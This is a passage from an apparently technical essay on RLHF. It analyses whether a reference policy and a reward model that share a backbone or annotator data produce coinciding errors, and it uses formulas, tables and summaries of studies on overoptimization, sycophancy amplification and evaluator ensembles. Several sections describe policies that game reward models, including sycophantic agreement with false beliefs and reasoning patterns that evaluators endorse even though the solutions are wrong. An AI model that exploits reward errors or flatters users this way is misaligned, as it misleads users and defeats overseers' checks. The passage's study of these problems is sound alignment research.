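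The most direct evidence in favor of sharing comes from the same paper. Malik and colleagues started with Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on demonstrations but not on preferences, and trained it separately against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured each resulting policy by its average score on nine tasks, where the starting model scored 54.1. They also had each reward model select the best of 16 responses from the starting model, and scored those selections on a different set of tasks.

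| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tülu, training prompts like those in PPO (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Based on Tülu, trained only on Skywork comparisons (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The remaining three were deliberately poor reward models based on Tülu, and they did badly in both uses.

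The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at selecting from 16 responses. With PPO, however, they improved the policy by only about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 6 for the matched Tülu-based models. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a smaller KL penalty. Among the matched models, benchmark accuracy made almost no difference to PPO results. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than simply download the highest-scoring one.

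The difference between the two uses makes sense if the mismatch matters mainly far from the imitator. Selecting the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and the imitator generated every response that could be selected. PPO can move the policy much further from the imitator. A reward model may therefore rank the imitator's ordinary responses very well and still give poor guidance once the policy has changed.

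### What the lineage result can and cannot show

By the definition used here, every reward model in the PPO experiment had the same backbone as the policy. Malik and colleagues describe the Llama-based reward models as coming from a different lineage, but Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens), because combining different tokenizers is complicated. So the experiment shows that different fine-tuning can reduce the benefit of PPO, but it doesn't test reward models with a different pretrained network.

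The two branches also differ in several ways. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had completed Meta's chat training, while the policy had been trained only on demonstrations. A later training stage can't be the whole explanation, because two of the successful reward models came from the final stage of the Tülu recipe. Differences in the fine-tuning prompts and responses are harder to rule out. The reward models trained only on Skywork comparisons came from the policy's lineage but used different prompts, and they also did worse with PPO.

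A better result after PPO doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model's scores were more accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), which Malik and colleagues discuss, finds that training is also affected by how much the scores vary across the policy's responses. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of them, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is correct. A shared lineage might help by making the scores vary more on the policy's own responses.

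Most importantly, an average over nine tasks is a poor measure of the damage coincident errors would do. Suppose a failure rises from 0.1% to 1% of responses, and each failure scores zero instead of the usual average of 60. The overall score drops by about half a point. The results of the nine matched reward models span 1.2 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If the failure occurs only on prompts unlike those in the nine tasks, the score doesn't change.

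A shared starting point doesn't prevent overoptimization. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a small policy with PPO against a reward model that started from a checkpoint with the same instruction tuning as the policy. The learned reward generally kept rising, while the score from a larger reward model rose early and then collapsed. Both reward models learned from the same preference data, so the larger one may have missed other errors they shared. Fu and Xue didn't train another policy against a reward model from an unrelated checkpoint, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the shared starting point made the collapse better or worse.

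### Reward models that follow the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) connect the two models even more closely. Their reward model, R2M, receives the policy's hidden states (the internal activations from which it predicts the next token) along with the text of the response. The hidden states change as the policy learns, so they give the reward model information about how the policy has changed. Huang, Xia and colleagues use the hidden states because these already contain information related to preferences. In their measurements, responses with similar hidden states tended to receive similar reward scores.

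After each policy update, R2M trains on pairs of the policy's responses to a prompt, with the response it scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. This training changes only the output layer and the added component that reads the hidden states. Compared with the same reinforcement learning method using a fixed reward model, R2M raised the win rate on a dialogue benchmark from 26.0% to 31.2% for a Qwen policy and from 30.2% to 38.2% for a Llama policy. On summarization, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When the researchers replaced the Llama policy's hidden states with random noise, the dialogue win rate was only 26.4%, so the hidden states did help.

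The reward model in the dialogue experiments was based on Llama, but the method also helped the Qwen policy. Some of the benefit of a close connection between the reward model and the policy may therefore come from current information about the policy, which doesn't require a shared backbone.

But this method also creates a new way for errors to coincide. Nobody labels the new pairs, so if R2M already overrates a response enough to rank it first, the update treats that response as the correct answer and raises its score relative to the others. The policy then produces more such responses, which supply more training pairs of the same kind. This did not happen on typical responses, since R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from about 69% before this training to between 77% and 79% after it, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary fixed reward model. But like the average task scores, accuracy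 on typical comparisons is weak evidence about rare responses that both models favor.

### Better on average, worse in the tail

The evidence for and against sharing fits together if sharing makes the reward model's errors smaller but more correlated with the imitator's. The formula for normally distributed errors shows how this could work. Let log w have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that with a shared backbone, e/β also has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with log w. With an unrelated and less suitable backbone, suppose that e/β has a standard deviation of 1.5 and no correlation with log w. These numbers are invented, but they give the following comparison, where the last row concerns outputs on which log w is more than three standard deviations above its average under the ideal policy:

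| | Shared backbone | Unrelated backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the ideal policy | 1.5 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Probability of the outputs that the imitator overproduces most | 6.7% | 2.3% |

The shared backbone is slightly better overall, but it makes those outputs about three times as likely. A developer comparing average results would choose it, and that could be the right choice for tasks where rare failures do little harm. If a rare failure can do serious harm, the unrelated backbone is better even though its scores are less accurate.

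The balance depends on how much accuracy a developer gives up by using another backbone. If the unrelated reward model had the same error size as the shared one, it would be better on both measures, with a divergence of 1 nat. If its errors were three times as large, the divergence would be 5 nats, and the policy would be much worse in general, though it would produce fewer of the imitator's worst excesses. Malik and colleagues' results show that using a poorly matched reward model can remove most of the benefit of training, so the harm from switching backbones may be substantial. Measuring it would require training imitators and reward models from several pretrained networks on the same human data, testing them in different combinations, and having people judge both rare and typical outputs.

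## What if the error is already in the human data?

Giving the two models separate backbones does not remove an error that both learned from people. Suppose the people who write demonstrations tend to agree with whoever is asking. The imitator learns to agree, and if the same people also prefer agreeable answers in comparisons, the reward model learns to reward agreement. The policy will then agree too much even if both models accurately capture what people wrote and chose.

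The same error can enter both datasets even if different annotators produce them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote one set of instructions for both demonstrations and comparisons and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also chose annotators partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings. A habit of the researchers could therefore have affected both datasets.

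The imitation ratio w = π0/h does not register this kind of error. If people agree too often and the imitator copies them exactly, w is 1 everywhere, so its covariance with e is zero no matter how biased the reward model is. The ideal policy π* has the habit too, because it starts from h. To see the problem, one has to compare the imitator with h°, the way people would respond if they acted as they would endorse on reflection:

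π0/h° = (π0/h) · (h/h°).

The first factor is the imitator's error, and the second is people's own habit. If the ideal policy is defined with h° instead of h, this product replaces w in the formula for how far the optimized policy departs from the ideal one.

### The imitator as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for the optimized policy, π̂ ∝ π0 · exp(r̂/β), as Bayes' theorem. The theorem multiplies a prior (what one believed before seeing some evidence) by a likelihood (how well each possibility accounts for the evidence) and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Here the imitator π0 is the prior, exp(r̂/β) is the likelihood, and π̂ is the posterior. The weight β sets how strongly the reward model's evidence counts, and a strong KL penalty makes the update modest (*Conditioning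 Predictive Models*, 2023).

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from not getting close enough to the right one. A bias in both datasets makes the target itself wrong, so a better training algorithm would only reproduce that wrong target more accurately.

They take the reward as given, and π̂ is the exact optimum wherever the reward came from. Reading π̂ as a summary of what two human datasets say about people's values requires more. Let y be a candidate for the response people would endorse, D the demonstrations and C the comparisons. Then

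P(y | D, C) ∝ P(y | D) · P(C | y, D).

The reward factor in π̂ stands in for P(C | y), without the D. This is correct if the demonstrations say nothing more about how people will judge comparisons once one knows what they truly value. A shared habit breaks this condition, because the demonstrations reveal the habit and the habit predicts the comparisons. (Even with independence the analogy is loose, since the imitator estimates how often people write something, which isn't the same as the probability that it is the best response.)

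Robotics researchers combine the two sources more explicitly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) update a belief about a person's reward function using demonstrations, then refine it by asking the person to compare robot movements. They assume that the demonstrations are independent of one another given the person's reward function. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, makes the same assumption about answers to comparison questions.

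Demonstrations and comparisons from the same people don't necessarily contain the same bias. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. In that case, the comparisons correct the demonstrations. If people demonstrate the aggressive maneuver three times as often as the timid one but prefer the timid one 3 to 1, the optimized policy at β = 1 chooses them equally often.

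### Counting one habit twice

Now suppose the bias is the same in both. A prompt has an agreeable answer and a blunt one, and on reflection people would want them equally often. In practice, they write the agreeable one three times as often and also prefer it 3 to 1 in comparisons. The imitator then gives the agreeable answer odds of 3. The Bradley–Terry model turns the 3-to-1 preference into a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1 points, which multiplies the odds by 3^(1/β):

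| β | Only the imitator has the habit | Only the reward model has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) | 9 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 3 (75%) | 9 (90%) | 27 (96%) |
| 0.2 | 3 (75%) | 243 (99.6%) | 729 (99.9%) |

The entries are the odds of the agreeable answer, with its probability in brackets. When both models have the habit, the odds are 3^(1 + 1/β), which is the earlier formula for a reward model that overrates familiar text, with α = 1.

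Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because both models have already learned their data perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction between two reasons a trained policy's outputs may be less varied than people's. Part of the gap comes from limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect training. The rest comes from the objective, which can leave a gap even with unlimited data. The paper doesn't measure how large either part is. In this example, the whole gap comes from the objective.

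### How much a second source is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how much one learns from several sources whose errors are correlated. If J equally reliable sources have errors with pairwise correlation ρ, together they are worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Two sources are worth 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.11 at ρ = 0.8. As J grows, the total approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarize what an additional correlated expert contributes as "usually very little".

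High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list an average of 0.60 among magazine staff forecasting advertising sales, and values from 0.76 to 0.97 in studies of medicine, economics and sports. But experts may agree because they are right, so these figures should be used with caution in the formula, which needs the correlation between the experts' errors.

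The same reasoning shows how to combine dependent sources. According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), N experts who repeat each other should each get 1/N of the weight that one of them would get alone. The model gives two equally reliable sources with correlation ρ a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) each. If both sources give odds of 3, the combined odds should be 9 when ρ = 0, about 4.3 when ρ = 0.5, and 3 when ρ = 1. The KL-regularized policy at β = 1 gives 9 regardless of ρ.

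This correction requires ρ, which nobody can work out just from knowing that the sources share an origin. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) shows that a common origin does not rule out any pattern of correlation. Even with the right ρ, the combined odds never fall below 3, although the correct odds are 1. Discounting keeps the habit from being counted twice but still counts it once, because it treats the shared error as noise that could have gone either way.

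Hiring different people for the two datasets may also help less than expected. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each judge takes a weighted average of several cues, and the correlation between the cues is central to how much the judges agree. If how confident a response sounds and how detailed it is have a correlation of 0.5, then the judgements of one annotator who looks only at confidence and another who looks only at detail will also have a correlation of 0.5. A shared error may arise even if the annotators have no bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model whose correct answers also tend to sound confident. A reward model trained on such answers learns that sounding confident is good, and then reinforces confident-sounding answers.

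### From annotators' bias to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed their covariance identity, which gives the change in any behavior's frequency, to study sycophancy. They score how strongly a response endorses a belief the user states or implies. A policy's sycophancy is its average score on prompts where that belief is false, so the measure excludes agreement with a user who is right and mistakes on prompts that express no belief.

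Take the simple case where each response either agrees with the false belief or corrects it, and suppose the imitator agrees with probability p. Under weak optimization (large β), the probability of agreeing changes by about

p · (1 − p) · Δ / β,

where Δ is the average learned reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues call Δ the mean reward gap. With p = 0.5, a gap of log 3 and β = 10, agreement rises from 50% to 52.7%.

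The reward gap comes from the human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues define annotators' bias as the log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is enough data, the mean reward gap equals this average (proof of Theorem 4). For example, if annotators prefer agreement 3 to 1 in every pair, the gap is log 3.

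If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, then by Theorem 5 the gap is at least the bias minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the model's average error in predicting these choices, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a bias of log 3, an average error of two percentage points and δ = 0.1, the gap is still at least 0.88.

Weak optimization can make agreement rarer even when annotators usually choose it. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.10, so the mean gap is negative and weak optimization would make agreement very slightly rarer. Stronger optimization has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example with rare high scores. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 65%.

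Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why annotators prefer agreement with a false belief. An agreeing answer may seem more supportive, or the annotator may hold the same belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it. A shared false belief would also connect the two datasets, since someone who holds it is likely both to write it into a demonstration and to choose it in a comparison.

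### How often do reward models prefer agreement?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues used versions of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA questions that add pressure from a user. In some, the user suggests an answer but claims to be unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), a 3-billion-parameter model based on OpenLLaMA, and Beaver-7B.

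On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user's false belief scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a policy trained on them would learn to agree with many false beliefs.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original.

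These results are better evidence that the reward gap affects behavior than that annotators' bias causes the reward gap, because the experiments did not measure that bias. The instructions may also have changed more than whether the responses agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward models may give the supportive responses higher scores for their encouraging style, and they did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing doesn't seem to be an error.

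### A habit the imitator has only partly learned

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the imitator always agrees or never does. Shapira and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to amplification. The same factor implies that an imitator that has only partly learned the habit is the most exposed. With the 3-to-1 reward bias from the earlier example, optimization changes the probability of agreeing as follows:

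| Imitator | Optimized, β = 1 | Optimized, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

If optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing by k, the probability of agreeing rises by the most percentage points when the imitator starts at 1/(1 + √k). This starting probability is 37% at β = 1, 25% at β = 0.5 and 10% at β = 0.25. As optimization gets stronger (lower β), an imitator needs to have learned less of the habit for the reward model to make it dominant.

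A small increase can also mean that the imitator had already learned the habit almost completely. In the last row, optimization adds less than one point to a policy that was already sycophantic nearly all the time. Measuring only the change between the imitator and the optimized policy would make this look like the safest case in the table.

Average rates also hide the difference. An imitator that agrees half the time on every prompt rises to 75% agreement at β = 1. One that always agrees on half the prompts and never on the rest also averages 50%, but optimization doesn't change that average.

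### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to stop the amplification while changing the optimized policy as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the imitator does, they find the one with the smallest KL divergence from π̂. It is the policy one gets by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

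λ = max( 0, β · log(m1/m0) ),

where m1 and m0 are, as before, the averages of exp(r̂/β) over responses with and without the behavior, here agreement. Since every agreeing response loses the same amount, the reward model's ranking within each group stays intact. The policy still learns to write better corrections.

In the 3-to-1 example, λ is log 3 at every β, and the corrected policy gives the agreeable answer odds of 3, the same as the imitator. The correction leaves the bias counted once instead of twice, as discounting a fully redundant source does. Equal odds would require an additional penalty of β · log 3, for a total of about 1.65 points at β = 0.5, and the developer would have to know that equal odds are right.

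The correction also needs a detector that recognizes agreement with false beliefs. People can express agreement through framing or selective emphasis, so any detector will make mistakes, and a policy optimized against it may exploit those mistakes. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they did not test their own correction.

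### Is it bias or taste?

If people really do want the agreeable answer more, even on reflection, the reward model is right to score it higher. The data look the same either way. Whether there is an error depends on r* and on how often the policy ought to give each answer:

| What the 3-to-1 preference reflects | Right odds, β = 1 | Right odds, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that people would reject on reflection | 1 | 1 |
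| Three quarters of people want one answer and a quarter want the other | 3 | 3 |
| Everyone values the agreeable answer log 3 points more | 9 | 27 |

The optimized policy gives odds of 9 and 27 in all three cases. In the last row, this is the ideal policy π*, with people's existing behavior as the anchor, so there is no error. The middle row assumes that the policy should give each answer as often as people want it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* adopts a target of this kind, and finds that at β = 1 the policy matches the reward model's preferences only if the reference model has no preference. In the middle row, the minority gets its answer 10% of the time instead of 25%, even though nobody is wrong.

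The choice is easier for false beliefs, because most people who ask whether muscle turns into fat would, on reflection, want the true answer, even if being told they were right felt better at the time. It is harder for tone, advice or politics, where people may disagree about what they would endorse.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, as in InstructGPT, r* is what the designers would conclude, and a preference the designers don't share is an error. If annotators' choices are evidence about something else, such as whether an answer is true, their shared habits are a flaw in the evidence. If annotators have the authority to decide, their considered preference for agreement settles the matter, and the remaining questions are whether they were representative and had time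 to reflect. Korbak and colleagues note that many projects recruited annotators from only one or two regions, and that disagreement among annotators makes the idea of a single true reward problematic.

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their preferences are sound. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from three projects, with agreement rates of 68% and 72% between annotators, and 63% and 77% between annotators and researchers. If two answers are equally good and each annotator independently picks the agreeable one three times out of four, two annotators will agree 62.5% of the time because of this habit alone. Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers raises the agreement rate further if the researchers share the habit.

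## How can one tell whether the errors coincide?

The covariance of the imitation ratio w and the reward error e, Cov_h(w, e), is the reward model's mean error on the imitator's responses minus its mean error on human responses. A developer can estimate both means from samples with trustworthy labels, without knowing w. Nobody can compute w for a given response, because nobody knows the probability that a person would have written exactly that text. If the imitator also writes things that people never write, the difference between the means includes the errors on those too.

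### Estimating the covariance from labels

1. Choose prompts that neither model has trained on, including unusual ones. For each prompt, collect a new response from the kind of person who wrote the demonstrations, and one from the imitator.
2. Ask trusted judges to compare the two responses without knowing which is which, and give them time to check facts.
3. Score both responses with the reward model.
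4. Subtract the judges' gap from the reward model's gap and average over prompts:

D = average of { [r̂(imitator's response) − r̂(human response)] − [r*(imitator's response) − r*(human response)] }.

A positive D means that the reward model overrates the imitator's responses relative to human responses. The human responses need to come from outside the training data, since the reward model may be unusually accurate on responses it was trained on.

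Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary constant in the reward, but the two gaps also need the same unit. A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are in log-odds, so if three out of four judges prefer the human response, it is log 3, or about 1.1 points, better. Ratings need a conversion, which Afrin and Shihab (2026) recommend fitting on a separate set of labelled responses in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint about groups of reward models and language-model judges. They warn that turning scores into ranks does not justify adding or subtracting them. Malik and colleagues used ranks because different reward models' scores aren't comparable. Ranks let them test which model's text a reward model favors, but ranks can't give an error in points.

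A mismatch of units can look like a covariance. Suppose that human responses are one point better than the imitator's on average, and the reward model orders all responses correctly but doubles every gap. It then scores human responses two points higher on average, so D is −1, as if the reward model were biased against the imitator. But doubling every gap only has the same effect as halving β.

### How many labels does it take?

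In the citation example, D is 0.18 points. With exact labels, 200 responses from each source would give an estimate of D with a standard error of about 0.045. If each label has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the same precision requires about 1,200 responses from each source.

Coinciding errors are much harder to detect in rare regions. It takes about 300 samples for a region with 1% of the imitator's outputs to appear at least once with 95% probability, and about 3,000 for a region with 0.1%. Even then, one appearance doesn't show that the imitator overproduces the region. The earlier region B has 0.1% of human outputs and 1% of the imitator's, and the reward model overrates it by 4.6 points. It contributes only 0.04 points to D, although optimization at β = 1 gives it half of the policy's probability. With the same label noise, it would take about 5,200 responses from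 each source for D to be two standard errors from zero.

Optimization makes such a region easier to find, so it is worth repeating the measurement on policies trained at several values of β. These are the average reward errors in points for the earlier example, where the two models' errors fall either in one region or in two:

| Source of the responses | Errors in one region | Errors in two regions |
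|---|---|---|
| People | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Imitator | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Policy, β = 4 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Policy, β = 2 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Policy, β = 1 | 2.3 | 0.41 |

It takes about 300 samples from the imitator to see region B at least once, again with 95% probability, but 96, 32 and 5 from the three policies. The evidence that the errors coincide is the change in average error from people to the imitator, before any optimization. The rise under optimization is not evidence of this, because it occurs in both columns.

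The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related check that Anthropic's researchers made in 2022. They scored a policy with both the preference model it was trained on and a second one. The scores agreed at first but diverged at high reward, where the first model scored the policy too highly. A comparison like this can only find errors that the second model doesn't share.

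### When the judges have the same habit

New labels from people who share the original annotators' bias will not reveal the error. If annotators prefer agreeable answers 3 to 1 and the reward model has learned this preference, new labels from similar annotators will match its scores, and the measured error will be zero.

In this case D is zero even with perfect labels, because the imitator has copied people's habit exactly. Perfect labels still show that the reward model overrates agreeable answers by 1.1 points relative to blunt ones, so a developer should also compare errors between kinds of response. The developer could also replace the ordinary human responses with ones that people wrote carefully and would endorse on reflection. If half of those are agreeable, compared with 75% of the imitator's, D becomes 0.27.

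### Why agreement between models can't settle it

Trusted labels are expensive, so it is tempting to look only at the models and treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't work for a group of judges. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is the judge's own. With J judges,

variance of the average judge's error = Var c + Var u / J,

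expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var u.

The common part c doesn't appear in the second line. With four judges and Var u = 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.375 whatever the common error is. The variance of the average error is 0.125 if there is no common error and 0.625 if Var c is also 0.5.

Their Proposition 4 is more general. Adding any zero-mean function a(y) to the true quality of each response, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. One therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the judges share an error or the responses really differ in quality without outside evidence or further assumptions.

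The argument also applies to an imitator and a reward model, whose outputs constrain their errors even less because the two models estimate different things. Suppose the imitator gives a made-up citation a probability of 10% and the reward model scores it one point above the plain answer. Both models may be right about people, so that w = 1 and e = 0. But people could instead write such citations 1% of the time and value them one point below the plain answer, so that w = 10 and e = 2. The models' outputs are the same in both cases. Human samples are needed to find out how often people write the citation, and trusted labels are needed to find out its value.

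*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgements of several evaluator models, in the hope that their weaknesses would differ. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

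### Errors in the reference

Researchers often use a stronger model instead of people as the reference. Afrin and Shihab show that this can make judges appear to share an error (Proposition 9). If the reference scores a response too low, every judge seems to overrate it. Random noise with variance τ² in the reference therefore adds τ² to the apparent variance of the judges' average error, but doesn't change how much the judges disagree.

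Two references can correct for this. One measures the judges' error against each reference separately and takes the covariance of the two measurements. The references' noise drops out if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation with four judges and a true variance of 0.625, the two methods gave these estimates:

| Noise variance τ² | One reference | Two references |
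|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

D is less sensitive to label noise, because independent noise averages out of a difference of means. The root-mean-square reward error, which the bounds on the optimized policy use, does need to be corrected for it. In the citation example this error is 0.63 on the imitator's outputs, but measuring it against single labels with a noise variance of 1 would give 1.18. With two independent labels for each output, one can recover the right value by multiplying the reward model's errors relative to each label, averaging the products, and taking the square root.

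The independence condition is hard to meet with real models. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as references, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each model's scores were true quality plus independent noise, the correlation should not be negative. So the condition seems to fail on open-ended prompts, where there is no answer key to use instead.

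Their other audits used five public reward models from three families (three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) as judges:

- With a Llama-based reference, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Noise in the single reference may make this figure too low, and errors that it shares with the judges may make it too high.
- When the judges chose the best of 32 responses, using four instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 standardized points for one generator, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another.
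- On 120 GSM8K problems with checked answers, the average of all five judges picked a correct solution 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had one among the 32 candidates. Single judges did about three percentage points worse. The generator was very weak and solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn labelled pairs into a guarantee about the chosen response. With 80 pairs, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, and the guarantee was empty in all 855 cases they tried. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

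### How often do reward models misjudge a policy's responses?

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model on the outputs of the policies it was meant to train. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer Stack Exchange questions and trained reward models starting from the fine-tuned versions. Two policies of different quality then answered 1,000 questions. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer to each question without knowing which policy had written which answer.

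The paper's abstract gives the best reward model's rate of disagreement with the annotators as 35%, but the main text gives it as about 40%. The higher figure fits the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report by model size, which are 60.5% for 7 billion parameters, 60.7% for 13 billion and 60.4% for 70 billion. A coin flip would agree half the time. Some of the mismatch probably comes from ordinary disagreement between people.

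This is evidence that the reward error is large on the policy's outputs, but not that it is correlated with w. There is no comparable figure for new human-written answers. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the reward model overrated the outputs that the policy produces too often.

Lu and colleagues also define SEAM, a measure that combines the two models. For each prompt, it weights the size of each of the reward model's misjudgements by the policy's probability of writing that response, then adds up the results. This sum is close to the reward model's average overestimate on the imitator's outputs. Getting the covariance would require subtracting the same average for human outputs. Because SEAM omits this subtraction, even a perfect imitator can have a bad SEAM value.

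The version they computed uses the log probability per token, which is negative, instead of the probability, and treats the lowest scores as the worst. If two responses are misjudged by the same amount, it ranks the one the policy is less likely to write as worse, which reverses the definition. Removing the worst 20% of training prompts by this score still improved the final policy, while removing a random 20% did not. So the score finds harmful prompts, but we can't attribute the improvement to finding errors that coincide.

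### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure what sharing does, one would cross two factors: whether the imitator and the reward model have the same backbone, and whether they learned from the same people's data. With backbones A and B, both models should come in both versions. Write L(A, B) for the loss in true reward with imitator A and reward model B. The effect of sharing a backbone is then

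½ [L(A, A) + L(B, B)] − ½ [L(A, B) + L(B, A)],

so it doesn't matter if one backbone is simply better. The same contrast works for the data.

The reward models should be equally accurate on human responses. Matching their accuracy on the imitator's outputs instead would remove part of the effect, because errors shared with the imitator make a reward model less accurate there. Equal accuracy isn't quite enough if the reward models are used to train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that which of two reward models trains a policy better can depend on the initial policy, even among initial policies with the same average true reward, because the spread of the scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it involves no training.

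The final scores have to come from careful human judges or, in a simulation, from a model whose scores define true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used such a gold-standard model to show that overoptimization shrinks over repeated rounds of training, with little further improvement after three. A simulation could also use a language model as the demonstrator. Then h is known for every response, and one can compute w directly. Measuring rare failures would require a large experiment. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 labelled responses per policy (for 80% power at the 5% significance level).

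No published study appears to have run the full experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward models' pretraining, but not whether the policy shared it. Lu and colleagues paired ten policies with ten reward models, but varied only the amount of training data. Malik and colleagues come closer. They tested whether reward models favor text from their own backbone, and varied both the base model and the preference data. The data had a separate effect. Reward models favored Tülu's responses more when trained on the Tülu preference data, which included Tülu's own responses. But this test had no trusted reward, and GPT-4o rather than people labelled the Tülu data.

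In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolate a related effect in a setting small enough to calculate every probability. A tiny network learns 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers. A program rewards the right answer and, by design, one wrong answer per problem. They vary how many problems share the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors fixed. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs.

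The direction depended largely on how much of the network's own tendency to give a wrong answer occurred on problems where the program accepted that answer, although the learning rate also mattered. In a further test, two repairs to the program removed the same number of errors, but the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the wrong answers a program accepts are ones the model already gives across many problems.

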